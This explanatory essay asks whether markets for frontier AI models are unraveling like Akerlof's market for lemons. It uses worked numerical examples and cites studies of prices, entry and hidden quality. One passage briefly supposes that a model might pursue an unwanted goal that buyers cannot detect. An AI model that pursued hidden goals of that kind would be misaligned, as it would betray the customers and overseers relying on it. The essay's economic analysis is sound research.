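# Are markets for frontier AI models unraveling like a market for lemons?

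## What a lemons market is, and how AI models are sold

A market for lemons is a market in which sellers know the quality of their goods, buyers do not, and the sellers of better goods therefore tend to leave. "Lemon" is American slang for a car that turns out to be bad after purchase. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) takes its example from the used-car trade and also applies the argument to health insurance, hiring and village moneylending. Akerlof shared the economics prize in 2001, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the prize (2001) called the article probably the most important single contribution to the literature on the economics of information.

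The market for large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, may have the same problem. A handful of developers sell access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, and they know a good deal about these models that customers do not. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) points out that users of AI systems often cannot verify quality before or after use. This raises the possibility of a lemons market, but hidden quality alone does not drive good sellers out, as simple arithmetic shows.

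### Akerlof's argument in numbers

Suppose each owner of a used car knows that it is worth q dollars to him or her, and q is spread evenly from 0 to 2,000 across all the cars. Each car is worth 1.5q to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. The average car is worth 1,000 dollars to its owner and 1,500 to a buyer, so the average sale would create 500 dollars of value.

But buyers cannot see q, so good and bad cars must sell at the same price, p. An owner sells only if p is at least q. At any price up to 2,000 dollars, the cars on offer therefore range in q from 0 to p, and the average one is worth p/2 to its owner. The average car is worth 1.5 times that to buyers, or 0.75p, which is less than the price. Above 2,000 dollars, every car is on offer, but the average one is worth only 1,500 dollars to buyers. So no car sells at any price.

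The market collapses in steps. At 2,000 dollars all owners offer their cars, but buyers will pay only 1,500. At 1,500 the owners of the best quarter withdraw, and the remaining cars are worth 1,125 to buyers. At 1,125 more owners withdraw, and buyers will pay about 844. Each round removes the best remaining cars and lowers the price by another quarter, until no cars are left. Unraveling, in the sense that matters for AI models, is this step-by-step exit of better sellers as the price buyers will pay falls. Akerlof, who used quality from 0 to 2 and the same factor of 3/2, compared it to bad money driving out good.

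If buyers value a car at 2.5q instead of 1.5q, the cars on offer at price p are worth 1.25p to them on average, which is more than the price. At 2,000 dollars every owner sells, the average car is worth 2,500 dollars to a buyer, and the whole stock trades at some price between the two figures, even though buyers know no more than before. When quality is spread evenly from zero, the market survives, lemons included, if buyers value the good at more than twice what it is worth to sellers, and collapses if they value it at less.

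How much hidden quality varies matters as much as the gains from trade. If buyers again value each car at 1.5 times its worth to its owner, but the worst car is now worth 1,000 dollars to its owner, perhaps because an inspection keeps wrecks off the market, then every car sells. At a price of 2,000 dollars, all owners are willing to sell, and the average car is worth 1,500 to its owner and 2,250 to a buyer. This gives some hope for AI models, because whatever buyers can measure for themselves narrows the range of hidden quality, and sellers of better models may then stay in the market.

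A lemons market can also collapse only partway. In *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Autor (2004) supposes there are only two kinds of used car. Good cars are worth 1,600 dollars to their owners and 2,000 to buyers, while lemons are worth 800 to their owners and 1,000 to buyers. If 40 percent of the cars are lemons, a car picked at random is worth 1,600 dollars to a buyer, just enough to keep the owners of good cars selling. At 50 percent it is worth only 1,500, so those owners stop selling, but lemons continue to trade at between 800 and 1,000 dollars. A large volume of sales is therefore weak evidence that a market has not unraveled.

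A lemons market arises when one side knows more than the other. Akerlof notes that if owners and buyers share the same estimates of each car's quality, even poor ones, cars trade at their expected worth. Nobody can yet confidently determine a model's goals from its internal workings, and a developer may be nearly as uncertain about them as its customers are. To that extent, customers face a risky product but not a lemons problem in Akerlof's sense. The lemons problem remains where the developer does know more, for example about which tests it ran or skipped and what the failures looked like.

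### Two opposite meanings of "unraveling"

Economists who study disclosure also use the word "unraveling", but to mean nearly the opposite. In their sense, sellers who can prove their quality end up revealing it, from the best down to the second worst.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses a box of apples to explain why sellers disclose quality. Buyers know only that the box holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may stay silent but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three." If the seller says "at least six," the buyer concludes that there are exactly six. Buyers assume the worst quality consistent with the statement, so the seller does best to tell the whole truth.

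Autor applies the idea to paintings, with values to sellers spread evenly from 0 to 100,000 dollars, buyers again paying 1.5 times as much, and a free appraisal that everyone trusts. An average unappraised painting would sell for 75,000 dollars, so owners of paintings worth more than that get them appraised. The price of the remaining unappraised paintings then falls to 56,250 dollars, which leads the next group to get appraisals, and the price falls again to about 42,000. The price drops to three quarters of its previous level each round, as it did with the used cars. Owners of good cars could only withdraw from the market, but owners of good paintings can prove their value because a credible appraisal exists. If the appraisal costs 5,000 dollars, Autor finds, only owners of paintings worth at least 10,000 get one, and the cheaper paintings do not sell at all.

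In theory, disclosure could fully rescue a market for AI models only under demanding conditions. Claims must be easy to check, and Grossman excludes promises such as that a product will make the buyer happy, because no third party could test them. Buyers must also know that the seller has the information. If some sellers don't know the quality of their own products, a bad seller can keep quiet and pass for one of them. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches Grossman's result with a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and may conceal but not falsify them. The salesman discloses everything only if the buyer can detect that something is missing. Milgrom shows that when the buyer can take in only a few of the pieces, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favorable ones and leaves out the rest. A developer that runs a new model through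 fifty standard tests and publishes ten is in much the same position. Buyers who understand the developer's incentives will assume that the other forty results are no better than the worst of the ten, but they will not learn what those results are.

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews evidence, mostly from health care, education and finance, that sellers often do not disclose quality on their own, contrary to the theory. The term "unraveling" is easy to confuse here, because the review uses it for voluntary disclosure and calls Akerlof's process a "death spiral." The worry about AI models is the death spiral. Unraveling in Akerlof's sense and unraveling in Grossman's and Milgrom's can hardly both be complete for the same quality, since good sellers who can prove their quality have no reason to leave.

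Buyers do not always use good information well. In an experiment by Erlei and colleagues, participants completed ten rounds of each of three tasks, choosing each time whether to delegate the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them lemons. Without any disclosure, participants used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common. Seeing each system's accuracy score but not its data-quality score improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. With both scores visible, participants avoided the lemons but delegated only about 58 percent of predictions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time. The experimenters fixed the share of lemons, so no seller could leave, and the experiment tests only the buyers' side of Akerlof's theory. The results fit that side poorly, because Akerlof assumes that buyers estimate average quality correctly.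 Buyers who overrate a bad pool will keep paying, which slows the exit of good sellers while the buyers lose money.

### Adverse selection, moral hazard and what buyers can learn

Akerlof's process is a case of adverse selection, in which quality differences that exist before the sale, and that one side cannot see, determine who trades. The buyer can also be the one who knows more. In Akerlof's insurance example, applicants know their own health, and rising premiums drive away the healthy ones, leaving insurers with the people most likely to claim. In AI, two firms might run the same model for customers at the same price, one using the full version and the other a compressed copy that costs less to run. If customers cannot tell the two apart, the firm running the full version makes less profit on every request and is more likely to leave the market.

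Moral hazard is a different problem, in which a seller lowers quality, or puts less effort into it, because the buyer cannot see the change. For example, a developer could give each answer less computing time once customers had built their software around its model. Quality can fall this way without any seller leaving the market, so evidence of decline after purchase does not establish adverse selection. The two problems can reinforce each other, though, because customers who expect such cuts will pay every developer less, including those who never make them.

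How bad either problem gets depends on when buyers find out what they bought. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, trace the usual classification of goods to Phillip Nelson, who separated search goods from experience goods in 1970, and to Michael Darby and Edi Karni, who added credence goods in 1973.

- With a search good, the buyer can judge quality before paying. A model's listed price and the maximum length of text it accepts are of this kind.
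- With an experience good, the buyer learns the quality by using it. A software company finds out within days or weeks whether a model can fix bugs in its own code.
- With a credence good, the buyer cannot judge quality even after use. Repair work is the standard example, since the car owner never learns whether the old part really needed replacing. Which model produced a given answer is often a credence quality, and so is whether the model would pursue some unwanted goal in a situation that has not yet come up.

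A subscription to an AI model has both visible and hidden quality. Buyers can measure visible quality, such as coding performance, speed and price, before purchase or soon after. They cannot measure hidden quality at reasonable cost, and this includes the model's goals and which model really answered. The lemons argument may fail for visible quality and hold for hidden quality, and a single verdict on "the AI market" would hide that difference.

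The distinction also determines which remedies work. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names, chains and licensing as institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality. A brand gives its owner a reason to maintain quality because disappointed customers can stop buying, but this works only if they notice when quality is poor. Dranove and Jin observe that even experienced buyers struggle to tell why a product failed. Brakes, for example, may wear out early because of a defect or hard driving. The cause of a wrong answer from an AI model is even harder to identify. It may be the model, the firm running it, the wording of the request, or chance, since models commonly pick their words partly at random.

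### Who sells AI models, and what each buyer sees

Several kinds of firm can stand between a trained model and the person who uses it. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) describe the supply chain for business customers who reach models through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to a model for a fee. Developers are at the top of the chain and train the models. Some, including Anthropic and OpenAI, keep the weights of their main models (the numbers that training produces) to themselves and let a few chosen cloud companies sell access. Others, such as DeepSeek, publish the weights so that anyone with enough computers can run the model. These are called open-weight models.

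Hosts run the models for customers. They include the large cloud companies and specialists such as Together AI and Groq, which mostly serve open-weight models. Resellers sit between customers and hosts. OpenRouter, the largest that Demirer and colleagues found, offers hundreds of models through one interface and charges customers a fee of about 5 percent. It can route each request to a host according to price or speed. Application makers buy access from any of these firms and build the models into chat services, coding tools or office software. One company can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, trains models, hosts them and puts them in its own products.

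Between January and December 2025, the number of developers on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 and the number of hosts from 27 to 90, according to Demirer and colleagues. Some open-weight models were served by more than 20 hosts. These hosts differ in price, speed, reliability and the length of text they accept, all of which customers can compare.

API customers usually pay per token, which is a word or part of one. Sellers charge separately for the tokens the customer sends, the tokens the model writes back, the tokens it uses for intermediate reasoning, and repeated text that the seller has stored, which has the lowest rate. Individuals and offices more often pay a flat monthly subscription, sometimes with a cap on use. Under a flat fee, each additional answer costs the seller money and brings in none, so the seller can raise profit by making answers cheaper to produce. Under per-token billing,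 the seller gains from longer answers and from running a cheaper model at the advertised model's rate. If the seller does not show the reasoning text, the customer cannot check the number of reasoning tokens on the bill.

| Where the customer buys | Usual billing | What the customer can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | Per token | Price, speed, results on the customer's own tasks | Goals, training, unpublished safety tests, unannounced changes |
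| Host of an open-weight model | Per token | Price, speed, uptime; answers against a separately run copy, at some expense | Whether the host runs the published weights unaltered |
| Reseller | Per token plus a fee | Price, uptime, results | The conduct of the host, and whether the request reached the advertised model |
| Application maker | Subscription or license | Usefulness of the answers, limits on use | Which model answered, and how much computing it used |

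Someone using a coding tool depends on the tool's maker, perhaps a reseller, a host and the model's developer, and each of them could have saved money by lowering quality in ways the user can't see. The firms in the middle may not know much more than the user does. A reseller may not know, for example, that one of its hosts runs a compressed copy of a model. But a reseller deals with many hosts and could test them against each other far more easily than any single customer could. Akerlof thought that merchants earned their living this way, by telling good merchandise from bad and vouching for it. According to Demirer and colleagues, OpenRouter's page for each model lists information such as price, uptime and popular applications, so the reseller mostly vouches there for quality that users can see for themselves.

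## What unraveling would look like in market data

If AI models are a lemons market, records of prices, quality and sellers should show it. *LLM eBay* (2026) proposes a marketplace for fine-tuned models, which sellers have trained further for a particular style or task. It warns that without such a marketplace, trade in these models will unravel until only low-quality ones remain. The warning is based on classic market theory, not on sales records. To test it, a researcher needs to know what the records would show if it were true, and what else could produce the same pattern.

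### A market with two kinds of seller

Suppose 100 firms each sell an AI service to one customer. A good service costs its seller 8 dollars and is worth 10 to the customer. A bad one costs 3 and is worth 4. Customers know the share of bad sellers, s, but not which sellers are bad, so they will pay at most the average value, 10 − 6s. Good sellers need at least 8 dollars, so they leave once s exceeds one third. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences states this condition more generally: good sellers leave when a good unit is worth more to them than the average unit is worth to buyers.

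To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that customers always pay the most they are willing to.

| Share of bad sellers | Good sellers active | Bad sellers active | Price | Average worth to customers | Profit per sale, good seller | Profit per sale, bad seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80 | 20 | 8.80 | 8.80 | 0.80 | 5.80 |
| 0.3 | 70 | 30 | 8.20 | 8.20 | 0.20 | 5.20 |
| 0.4 | 0 (60 have left) | 40 | 4.00 or less | 4.00 | none | 1.00 or less |

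At s = 0.4, customers would pay $7.60 for a service picked at random, and a good seller would lose 40 cents on each sale. Once the 60 good sellers leave, customers know that only bad services remain and pay no more than $4. The price can then fall further. While good sellers were in the market, a bad seller who asked for $7 would have revealed that its service was bad, because no good seller could afford to charge so little. Once the good sellers are gone, bad sellers no longer need to hide their quality, so they can undercut each other down to their cost of $3.

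Market data give little warning of unraveling. As s rises from 0.2 to one third, the price slips from 8.80 to 8.00 and the number of sales stays the same. Just past one third, the price and the average quality both drop by half or more. The good sellers' profits shrink from 80 cents to nothing before that drop, but outsiders rarely see those profits.

The share of bad sellers can rise in two ways. New ones can enter, attracted by a profit of 5.80 dollars per sale, and 21 of them would push the share past one third. Existing good sellers can also turn bad, and 14 would be enough. A seller who switches saves 5 dollars and lowers the price customers will pay every seller by only 6 cents. Akerlof made the general point that the rewards for good quality go mostly to the whole group of sellers whose average the buyer relies on, rather than to the seller who provides it.

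These numbers change a good deal if customers can run even a crude test. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, every good AI system had a high accuracy score, and so did one lemon in three. If customers in the example had a test like that, all 60 good sellers and about 13 bad ones would pass at s = 0.4. A service that passed would be worth 8.91 on average, and the good sellers would stay. They would leave only when s went above 0.6. The test gives less protection if bad sellers learn to pass it. At s = 0.4, the good sellers would leave once more than three quarters of the bad ones could pass. *LLM eBay* describes an incentive of this kind, since sellers of fine-tuned models can gain more by adjusting the reported description of a model's style than by improving the model.

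Real AI services do not divide neatly into good and bad sellers. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026), which covers networks of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user), stresses that an agent's quality is probabilistic, depends on context, and drifts over short periods. A firm may sell good translation but bad legal research, and its quality may change from one month to the next. The share of bad sellers therefore has to be defined for one use at one time, and a single good answer does not show whether the seller is good.

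### Five signatures

In an unraveling market, the better sellers leave or lower their quality, so which sellers leave matters more than how many. If the firms that left delivered worse service than those that stayed, ordinary competition is enough to explain their exit. Lists of active sellers also don't show when a firm keeps its name and customers but replaces its service with a much worse one.

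This prediction depends on good service costing more to supply. If a well-run host with newer chips can supply the good service for $2 while a careless rival spends $3 on the bad one, a falling price drives out the careless rival first. Selection can also reverse in insurance. *Selection in Insurance Markets* (Einav and Finkelstein, 2011) reviews studies that found adverse selection in some insurance markets but not in others, and "advantageous selection", in which the people who buy cover are the better risks, in a few. Before looking for exits, a researcher should find out whether hidden quality costs AI sellers much to provide. Running a full-size model instead of a compressed copy clearly does.

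The price premium for better products should shrink before good sellers leave the market. With no test, good and bad services sell at the same price, so there is no premium. With the crude test, services that pass sell for $5.54 more than services that fail when s is 0.2. The premium falls to $4.91 at s = 0.4 and to $4.00 at the point where good sellers leave. A good service is worth $6 more than a bad one throughout, but buyers pay less for a pass because more of the passes are false. The premium can also shrink because the cheaper services have really improved, which is not a problem, so it is informative only alongside a measurement of the quality gap.

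The most direct sign of unraveling is a fall in the quality of the answers customers receive. The best model on sale may improve every month while the average answer gets worse. Average quality can also fall because customers knowingly choose small, cheap models for simple work, which is not a lemons problem. A better test compares services sold under the same name at different dates. Even then, a decline could be moral hazard, in which sellers cut quality without any of them leaving the market.

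A drop in sales is a weaker sign of unraveling for AI than for used cars. In the example, sales fall from 100 to 40 only because each firm serves one customer. An AI host can rent more computers, so the 40 bad sellers might serve all 100 customers. Sales would then fall only if customers gave up, and the experiment by Erlei and colleagues suggests that they do so slowly. Participants who saw no scores or only accuracy scores handed about 60 percent of decisions to an AI system when three systems in ten were lemons, 48 percent when six were, and 33 percent when nine were.

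Low volume can have causes other than unraveling, as Akerlof's evidence shows. In a 1956 survey of American families, 63 percent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, against 31 percent of those over 65, although the need for it rises with age. That fits a market in which insurers fear that older applicants are the sick ones. But Akerlof also notes that most medical insurance was group insurance, which generally required a job, so retirement alone would have cut coverage sharply.

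Finally, buyers who can test should do better than buyers who cannot. At s = 0.2, a customer who can recognize a good service pays 8.80 for something worth 10 and gains 1.20, while other customers break even on average. At s = 0.3 the gain is 1.80. Akerlof's example is village credit in India, where large city banks lent at 6 to 10 percent and local moneylenders charged 15, 25 or 50 percent. The moneylender could lend safely because he knew the borrowers, but an outsider who borrowed in the city to lend in the village would have attracted the worst borrowers and lost money.

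The advantage of testing eventually stops growing as lemons become more common, because a buyer who can spot good sellers still needs some to buy from. Erlei and colleagues paid participants 30 coins for each correct decision. Participants who saw accuracy scores earned 36 more coins per ten-round task than uninformed participants when three systems in ten were lemons, 24 more when six were, and 8 more when nine were, though the last difference could be chance. Participants who saw both quality scores in the market with nine lemons earned 91 more, because they could pick out the one good system. A gap between informed and uninformed buyers is therefore evidence of hidden quality differences, but it is evidence of unraveling only if it changes as better sellers leave.

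Economists have had mixed success finding such patterns even in the textbook markets. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences noted in 2001 that a direct test on second-hand small trucks found no support for the lemons theory, while studies of car insurance reached conflicting results. It said tests are hard because adverse selection is difficult to distinguish from moral hazard, and because buyers and sellers reduce the effect themselves, for example by signaling quality.

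### What looks like unraveling but is not

A price drop from 9 dollars to 3 could have at least four causes. In the two-type example, customers pay 9 dollars when one seller in six is bad, and the price falls to 3 after the good sellers leave and the bad ones undercut each other. The price could also drop from 9 dollars to 3 because costs fell while sellers kept a margin of 1 dollar.

| What happened | Cost of good service | Average worth of what customers receive | Good sellers |
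|---|---|---|---|
| Costs fell | 8 → 2 | 10 → 10 | Stay, with the same margin |
| Subsidized price war | 8 → 8 | 10 → 10 | Stay while the money lasts, losing 5 per sale |
| Commoditization | 2 → 2 | 10 → 10 | Stay if their costs are low; margin falls from 7 to 1 |
| Unraveling | 8 → 8 | 9 → 4 | Leave |

Customers gain 7 dollars per purchase after the cost fall and 1 dollar after the collapse, but the price alone doesn't distinguish the two. The quality-adjusted price is a better measure, because after a collapse nobody sells a service worth 10 dollars at any price. But it is only as reliable as the performance test behind it. If the bad service passes the test, a collapse looks like a fall in the price of good service.

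Prices of AI models have fallen by far more than this. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. It finds a break in the trend in May 2024, which it interprets as a shift from price cuts driven by technology to ones driven by competition, but the statistical test can only date the break, not identify its cause. Market concentration also declined. An index that adds up the squares of sellers' percentage market shares, and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly the difference between two equal-sized firms and five. New competitors are a sign of health if their services are good, but in the two-type example, an influx of bad sellers would also lower the index.

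Commoditization, in which many sellers offer nearly the same thing and compete on price, is the easiest pattern to mistake for unraveling, because it also shrinks the premium and drives firms out. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) analyzes a platform that directs users' requests to the cheapest provider that meets a quality requirement. The winner's margin settles at the gap between its own average cost and that of the next-cheapest qualified provider. If three hosts can supply the good service at costs of 2, 3 and 8 dollars, the first wins nearly all the business at a price of about 3 dollars. The third has to leave although its service is just as good, and customers lose nothing when it does. But if the quality requirement does not detect a compressed copy of a model, the cheapest "qualified" host may be one that serves such a copy. Price competition then drives out hosts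 that serve the full model, which is unraveling in the quality that customers cannot see.

A subsidized price war can also drive out good sellers. Investors may fund a firm to sell at 3 what costs it 8, in the hope of winning customers, and equally good rivals without such backing may close. As in Akerlof's story, good sellers leave because the price is too low, but buyers' ignorance of quality is not the cause. The price should rise again when the money runs out, whereas after unraveling it stays low because customers have no reason to pay more for what remains.

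Fraud can occur without a fall in prices. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", services that claim to give access to official models without regional limits, and identified 17 that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Tests of three found widespread differences in behavior from the official models. Some of the access points tested also showed evidence consistent with false claims about which model was answering. Customers of such services may well be cheated, but that alone does not show that honest sellers are leaving.

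Akerlof distinguished the loss to cheated buyers from the loss that occurs when honest sellers are driven out. In the two-type example at s = 0.2, a customer who pays $8.80 and gets a bad service loses $4.80, but this is mostly a transfer to the seller. At s = 0.4, the 60 good sellers leave, and $120 of the $160 in value that the market could have created is lost, with nobody receiving it. Fraud can still lead to unraveling if it makes customers distrust honest sellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* lists damage to the official providers' reputation among the harms, and a researcher could check whether those providers lose business or have to cut prices where fakes are common.

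### When a market unravels only partway

These causes can also operate together. In the 1990s Harvard University began contributing the same amount toward an employee's health insurance whichever plan the employee chose. Cutler and Zeckhauser (1998) report in *Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* that the most generous plan disappeared within three years, while more modest plans remained. As in Akerlof's insurance example, the buyers knew more than the sellers.

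Cutler and Zeckhauser illustrate unraveling with an example from health insurance. Treating a sick person costs $70 under a moderate plan and $100 under a generous one. Sick people value the extra generosity at $40, more than the $30 it costs, so they ought to have it. But if the sick choose the generous plan and the healthy, who cost $40, choose the moderate one, the premiums that cover costs are $100 and $40. The sick then pay $60 more for extra generosity they value at $40, so they switch to the moderate plan and the generous plan has no members left.

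Meanwhile, *Paying for Health Insurance*, by Cutler and Reber, finds that stronger competition after the reform lowered Harvard's premiums by nearly 10 percent relative to the Boston area. It estimates the loss from adverse selection at 2 percent of baseline health spending and concludes that the reform was worthwhile on balance. Customers can thus benefit from competition and lose the best product in the same few years.

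Total sales can hide the change. Many expected a death spiral when New York adopted community rating, which required insurers to charge the same premium to people of different health. Buchmueller and DiNardo, in *Did Community Rating Induce an Adverse Selection Death Spiral?*, compared New York with Pennsylvania and Connecticut and found no collapse in coverage. They did find a dramatic shift from indemnity insurance, which generally lets patients choose their doctors, to health maintenance organizations, which restrict the choice. The whole country was moving that way, but New York's small-group and individual markets moved significantly further than those of the other two states. Without the comparison, a researcher could easily have attributed the whole shift to the national trend.

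How far a market falls depends on the worst product it will accept. *Adverse Selection with Quality Variance* (Zhang, Zhou and Sun, 2026) studies a market in which buyers pay up to ξ times the average quality, and sellers whose quality is above that amount leave. If quality is spread evenly above a minimum q₀, and ξ is between 1 and 2, average quality stops falling at q₀ / (2 − ξ). For example, if sellers' quality, measured by what it costs them, runs evenly from 2 to 10 dollars, and buyers pay 1.5 times the average, average quality falls from 6 dollars to 4.

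1. The average is 6, so buyers pay up to 9, and sellers with quality above 9 leave.
2. The average of the rest is 5.50, so buyers pay up to 8.25, and more sellers leave.
3. The process slows down and stops when the average is 4 and buyers pay up to 6. Sellers with quality from 2 to 6 stay, and the better half of the market has gone.

Small changes in the multiple buyers pay or in the minimum quality make a large difference. If buyers pay only 1.2 times the average, only the lowest-quality eighth of sellers stay. If a regulator or the buyers' own tests raise the minimum from 2 to 4, and buyers still pay 1.5 times the average, every seller above the new minimum stays. Zhang and colleagues also find that when quality follows a bell curve, a wider spread lowers the level at which the market settles. These results are theoretical, and real buyers do not apply a fixed multiple. For AI, tests of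 visible quality set a minimum, because a coding model that cannot fix simple bugs will find few customers at any price.

A partly unraveled market is hard to recognize once it has settled. Sellers have stopped leaving, prices and quality are steady, and sales may be growing. In the example above, quality still varies between 2 and 6, so customers who can test still do better than those who cannot. That gap may be the only one of the five signatures still visible. To detect the others, researchers have to observe the market while it is changing or compare it with a similar market in which buyers can check quality.

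| Signature | What would count for unraveling | What would count against it | Usual confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better sellers leave or cut quality | Among sellers with similar visible quality, those with the best hidden quality leave or cut back first | The worst sellers leave first, and better ones enter | A price war that closes firms with less money |
| The premium for better products shrinks | The premium falls while the measured quality gap stays the same | The premium holds, or falls only as fast as the gap | Cheaper rivals catching up |
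| Delivered quality falls | Services with the same advertised name give worse results, and better sellers are leaving | Repeated tests give steady or better results | Moral hazard; customers knowingly choosing cheaper models |
| Volume falls as buyers withdraw | Sales fall, or grow more slowly, in uses where customers cannot check quality | Sales grow as fast there as in uses where they can | Rising demand for AI overall; buyers who are slow to react |
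| Buyers who can test do better | Their advantage at the same price widens as the share of bad sellers rises | Both groups get the same quality for the same price | Buyers who test are larger, more skilled, or get discounts |

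## Testing capability: prices, measured quality and who leaves the market

The economics blogger Michael Cameron (2024), in *Information asymmetry, adverse selection, and large language models*, forecast that the makers of high-quality language models would drop out of the market. Applying Akerlof's argument, he reasoned that users who cannot judge a model will pay only what a bad one is worth, which does not cover the cost of a good one. Cameron doubted that the usual remedies would help. Users who cannot judge a model's answers learn little from a free trial, and makers of poor models can afford trials and advertising too. He thought the same might happen to safety, but data on capability cannot test that.

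A different argument for a similar outcome appeared that December, when OpenAI released the full version of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and much of the public was unimpressed. Few people ask a model for anything near the limit of its ability, so they may not notice when that limit rises or see a reason to pay for the improvement. Developers might build better models anyway, because investors are betting on much larger returns later.

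If investors' money keeps the best developers in business while customers move to worse models, the developers' survival is weak evidence that buyers can recognize quality. The test therefore has to cover what customers choose and what they pay, as well as which sellers remain.

### Entry and exit

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had leading models in 2024, and all three still sell models, which are now much better. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a capability index. The best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137. In September 2026, Epoch scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is about 8 points.

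Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng compiled the most detailed record of entry. They collected OpenRouter's public pages, partly through the Internet Archive, and added data on firms' use of models on Microsoft's Azure cloud between July 2023 and June 2025. They measured quality with scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs standard tests (benchmarks) on AI models. The number of models that had ever appeared on OpenRouter rose from 253 to 651 during 2025. Most of the new developers published their models' weights. By December, 75 of the 85 developers offered open-weight models, and the number with closed models, whose weights stay private, had been 10 since April.

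These counts are cumulative, so they show entry but not exit. A developer that left the market in March would still be among the 85 in December. According to Demirer and colleagues, sellers have withdrawn some models, but fewer than one might expect.

Counts of models on sale at a given time are more useful here. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the number of active text models rose from 22 in January 2024 to 453 in April 2026, while the number of developers working on such models rose from 9 to 47. The OECD also tracks an "economic frontier", the best measured performance available at each price. Two developers had models on it three years ago, and eight do now. If the better sellers were leaving, this number should have fallen.

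Individual models do lose their place quickly. The ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60 percent of tokens that month, around 30 percent in September and none in February, when none of them existed yet. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5, which dominated earlier in the year, had almost no users left. The lead in the capability ranking has also changed more often since April 2024. Before that, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led for about a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes GPT-4's time at the top of its index as a record. Akerlof's process would also produce high turnover, but the better products would be the ones to disappear. In these data, higher-scoring models replaced lower-scoring ones.

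The OECD brief warns that developers may offer their most capable models only to selected customers, which could favor large companies in fields such as finance and cybersecurity. The best model would then be missing from the open market, which could be mistaken for unraveling even though customers had not refused to pay for it.

### The price of a fixed level of capability

Prices have fallen steeply, as they would in an unraveling market. To find out whether customers pay less for the same quality or for worse quality, Demirer and colleagues tracked the price of the cheapest model on OpenRouter at each level of Artificial Analysis's index, which combines eight tests of science, mathematics, coding and other skills. The price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. By comparison, Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, cut the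 cost of computing roughly a hundredfold per decade.

Meanwhile, the average price customers paid hardly changed. In 2025 it stayed near $1 per million tokens sent and moved between $2 and $4 per million received. Customers used the savings to buy better models. In January 2025 the median token on OpenRouter came from a model that scored 0.30 on the index, and in December it came from one that scored 0.44. For comparison, GPT-4 scored 0.24.

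The *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published a later version of the study in summer 2026. Its abstract, which the journal's managing editor reprinted (Taylor (2026), in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*), keeps the thousandfold estimate. Passages quoted in the German newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger* repeat the rise from 0.30 to 0.44 and attribute the price fall to designs that need less computation for the same capability, more efficient hardware and software, and competition. The first two lower the cost of good service, so good sellers can cut prices and stay in business.

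Other estimates of the fall differ by a wide margin, mostly because they hold different things constant.

- Epoch AI measured what it cost to match milestone scores on six tests. The price of GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and across all the milestones the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the overall rate at 13-fold a year.
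- *Inference costs for hard coding tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the results of running all the major models on WeirdML, a coding benchmark. The cost per task at a given accuracy often fell by more than a factor of 100 in two years.
- The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for text models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026.
- *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* estimates that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.

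| Source | What stays fixed | Approximate fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | GPT-4's test score, at the cheapest seller | 32-fold |
| Epoch AI | Milestone scores on six tests | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| *Inference costs for hard coding tasks* | Accuracy on a set of coding tasks | Often more than 10-fold |
| OECD | Quality across text models in general | 2-fold |
| *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* | The tier a model belongs to | 1.6-fold to 1.9-fold |

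The first three estimates track the lowest price at which any seller offers an older level of quality, but few customers want only last year's quality. A lemons problem would also distort these estimates most, because among several hundred models, the cheapest one with a given score is more likely than most to have a score that overstates its quality.

Investors' subsidies could also explain low prices, and the price increases that end a subsidized price war may have begun. *The Unsustainable Subsidy* (Tunguz, 2026), a venture investor's analysis of three years of list prices, finds that the price of OpenAI's flagship model fell for a time and then rose, and that prices of budget models rebounded too. Newer models are usually more capable, so a higher list price does not necessarily mean a higher quality-adjusted price. But the increases are hard to reconcile with unraveling, which would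 keep prices low.

### Price per token and price per task

Customers pay for tokens, but they want finished work, and the number of tokens per job has grown. If the price falls from $10 to $1 per million tokens, a chat answer of 1,000 tokens costs a tenth of a cent instead of a cent. But an agent, which plans, searches and corrects its own mistakes, might use 500,000 tokens on one job. That job would cost 50 cents at the lower price, so a customer who starts using agents can pay more even though each token is cheaper.

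The OECD brief warns that for this reason the effective cost of using AI may rise even as token prices fall. Agentic systems accounted for a small share of tokens on OpenRouter in 2024 and more than half by 2026, according to a Yale University press release, *Analysis of 380 trillion AI tokens* (2026).

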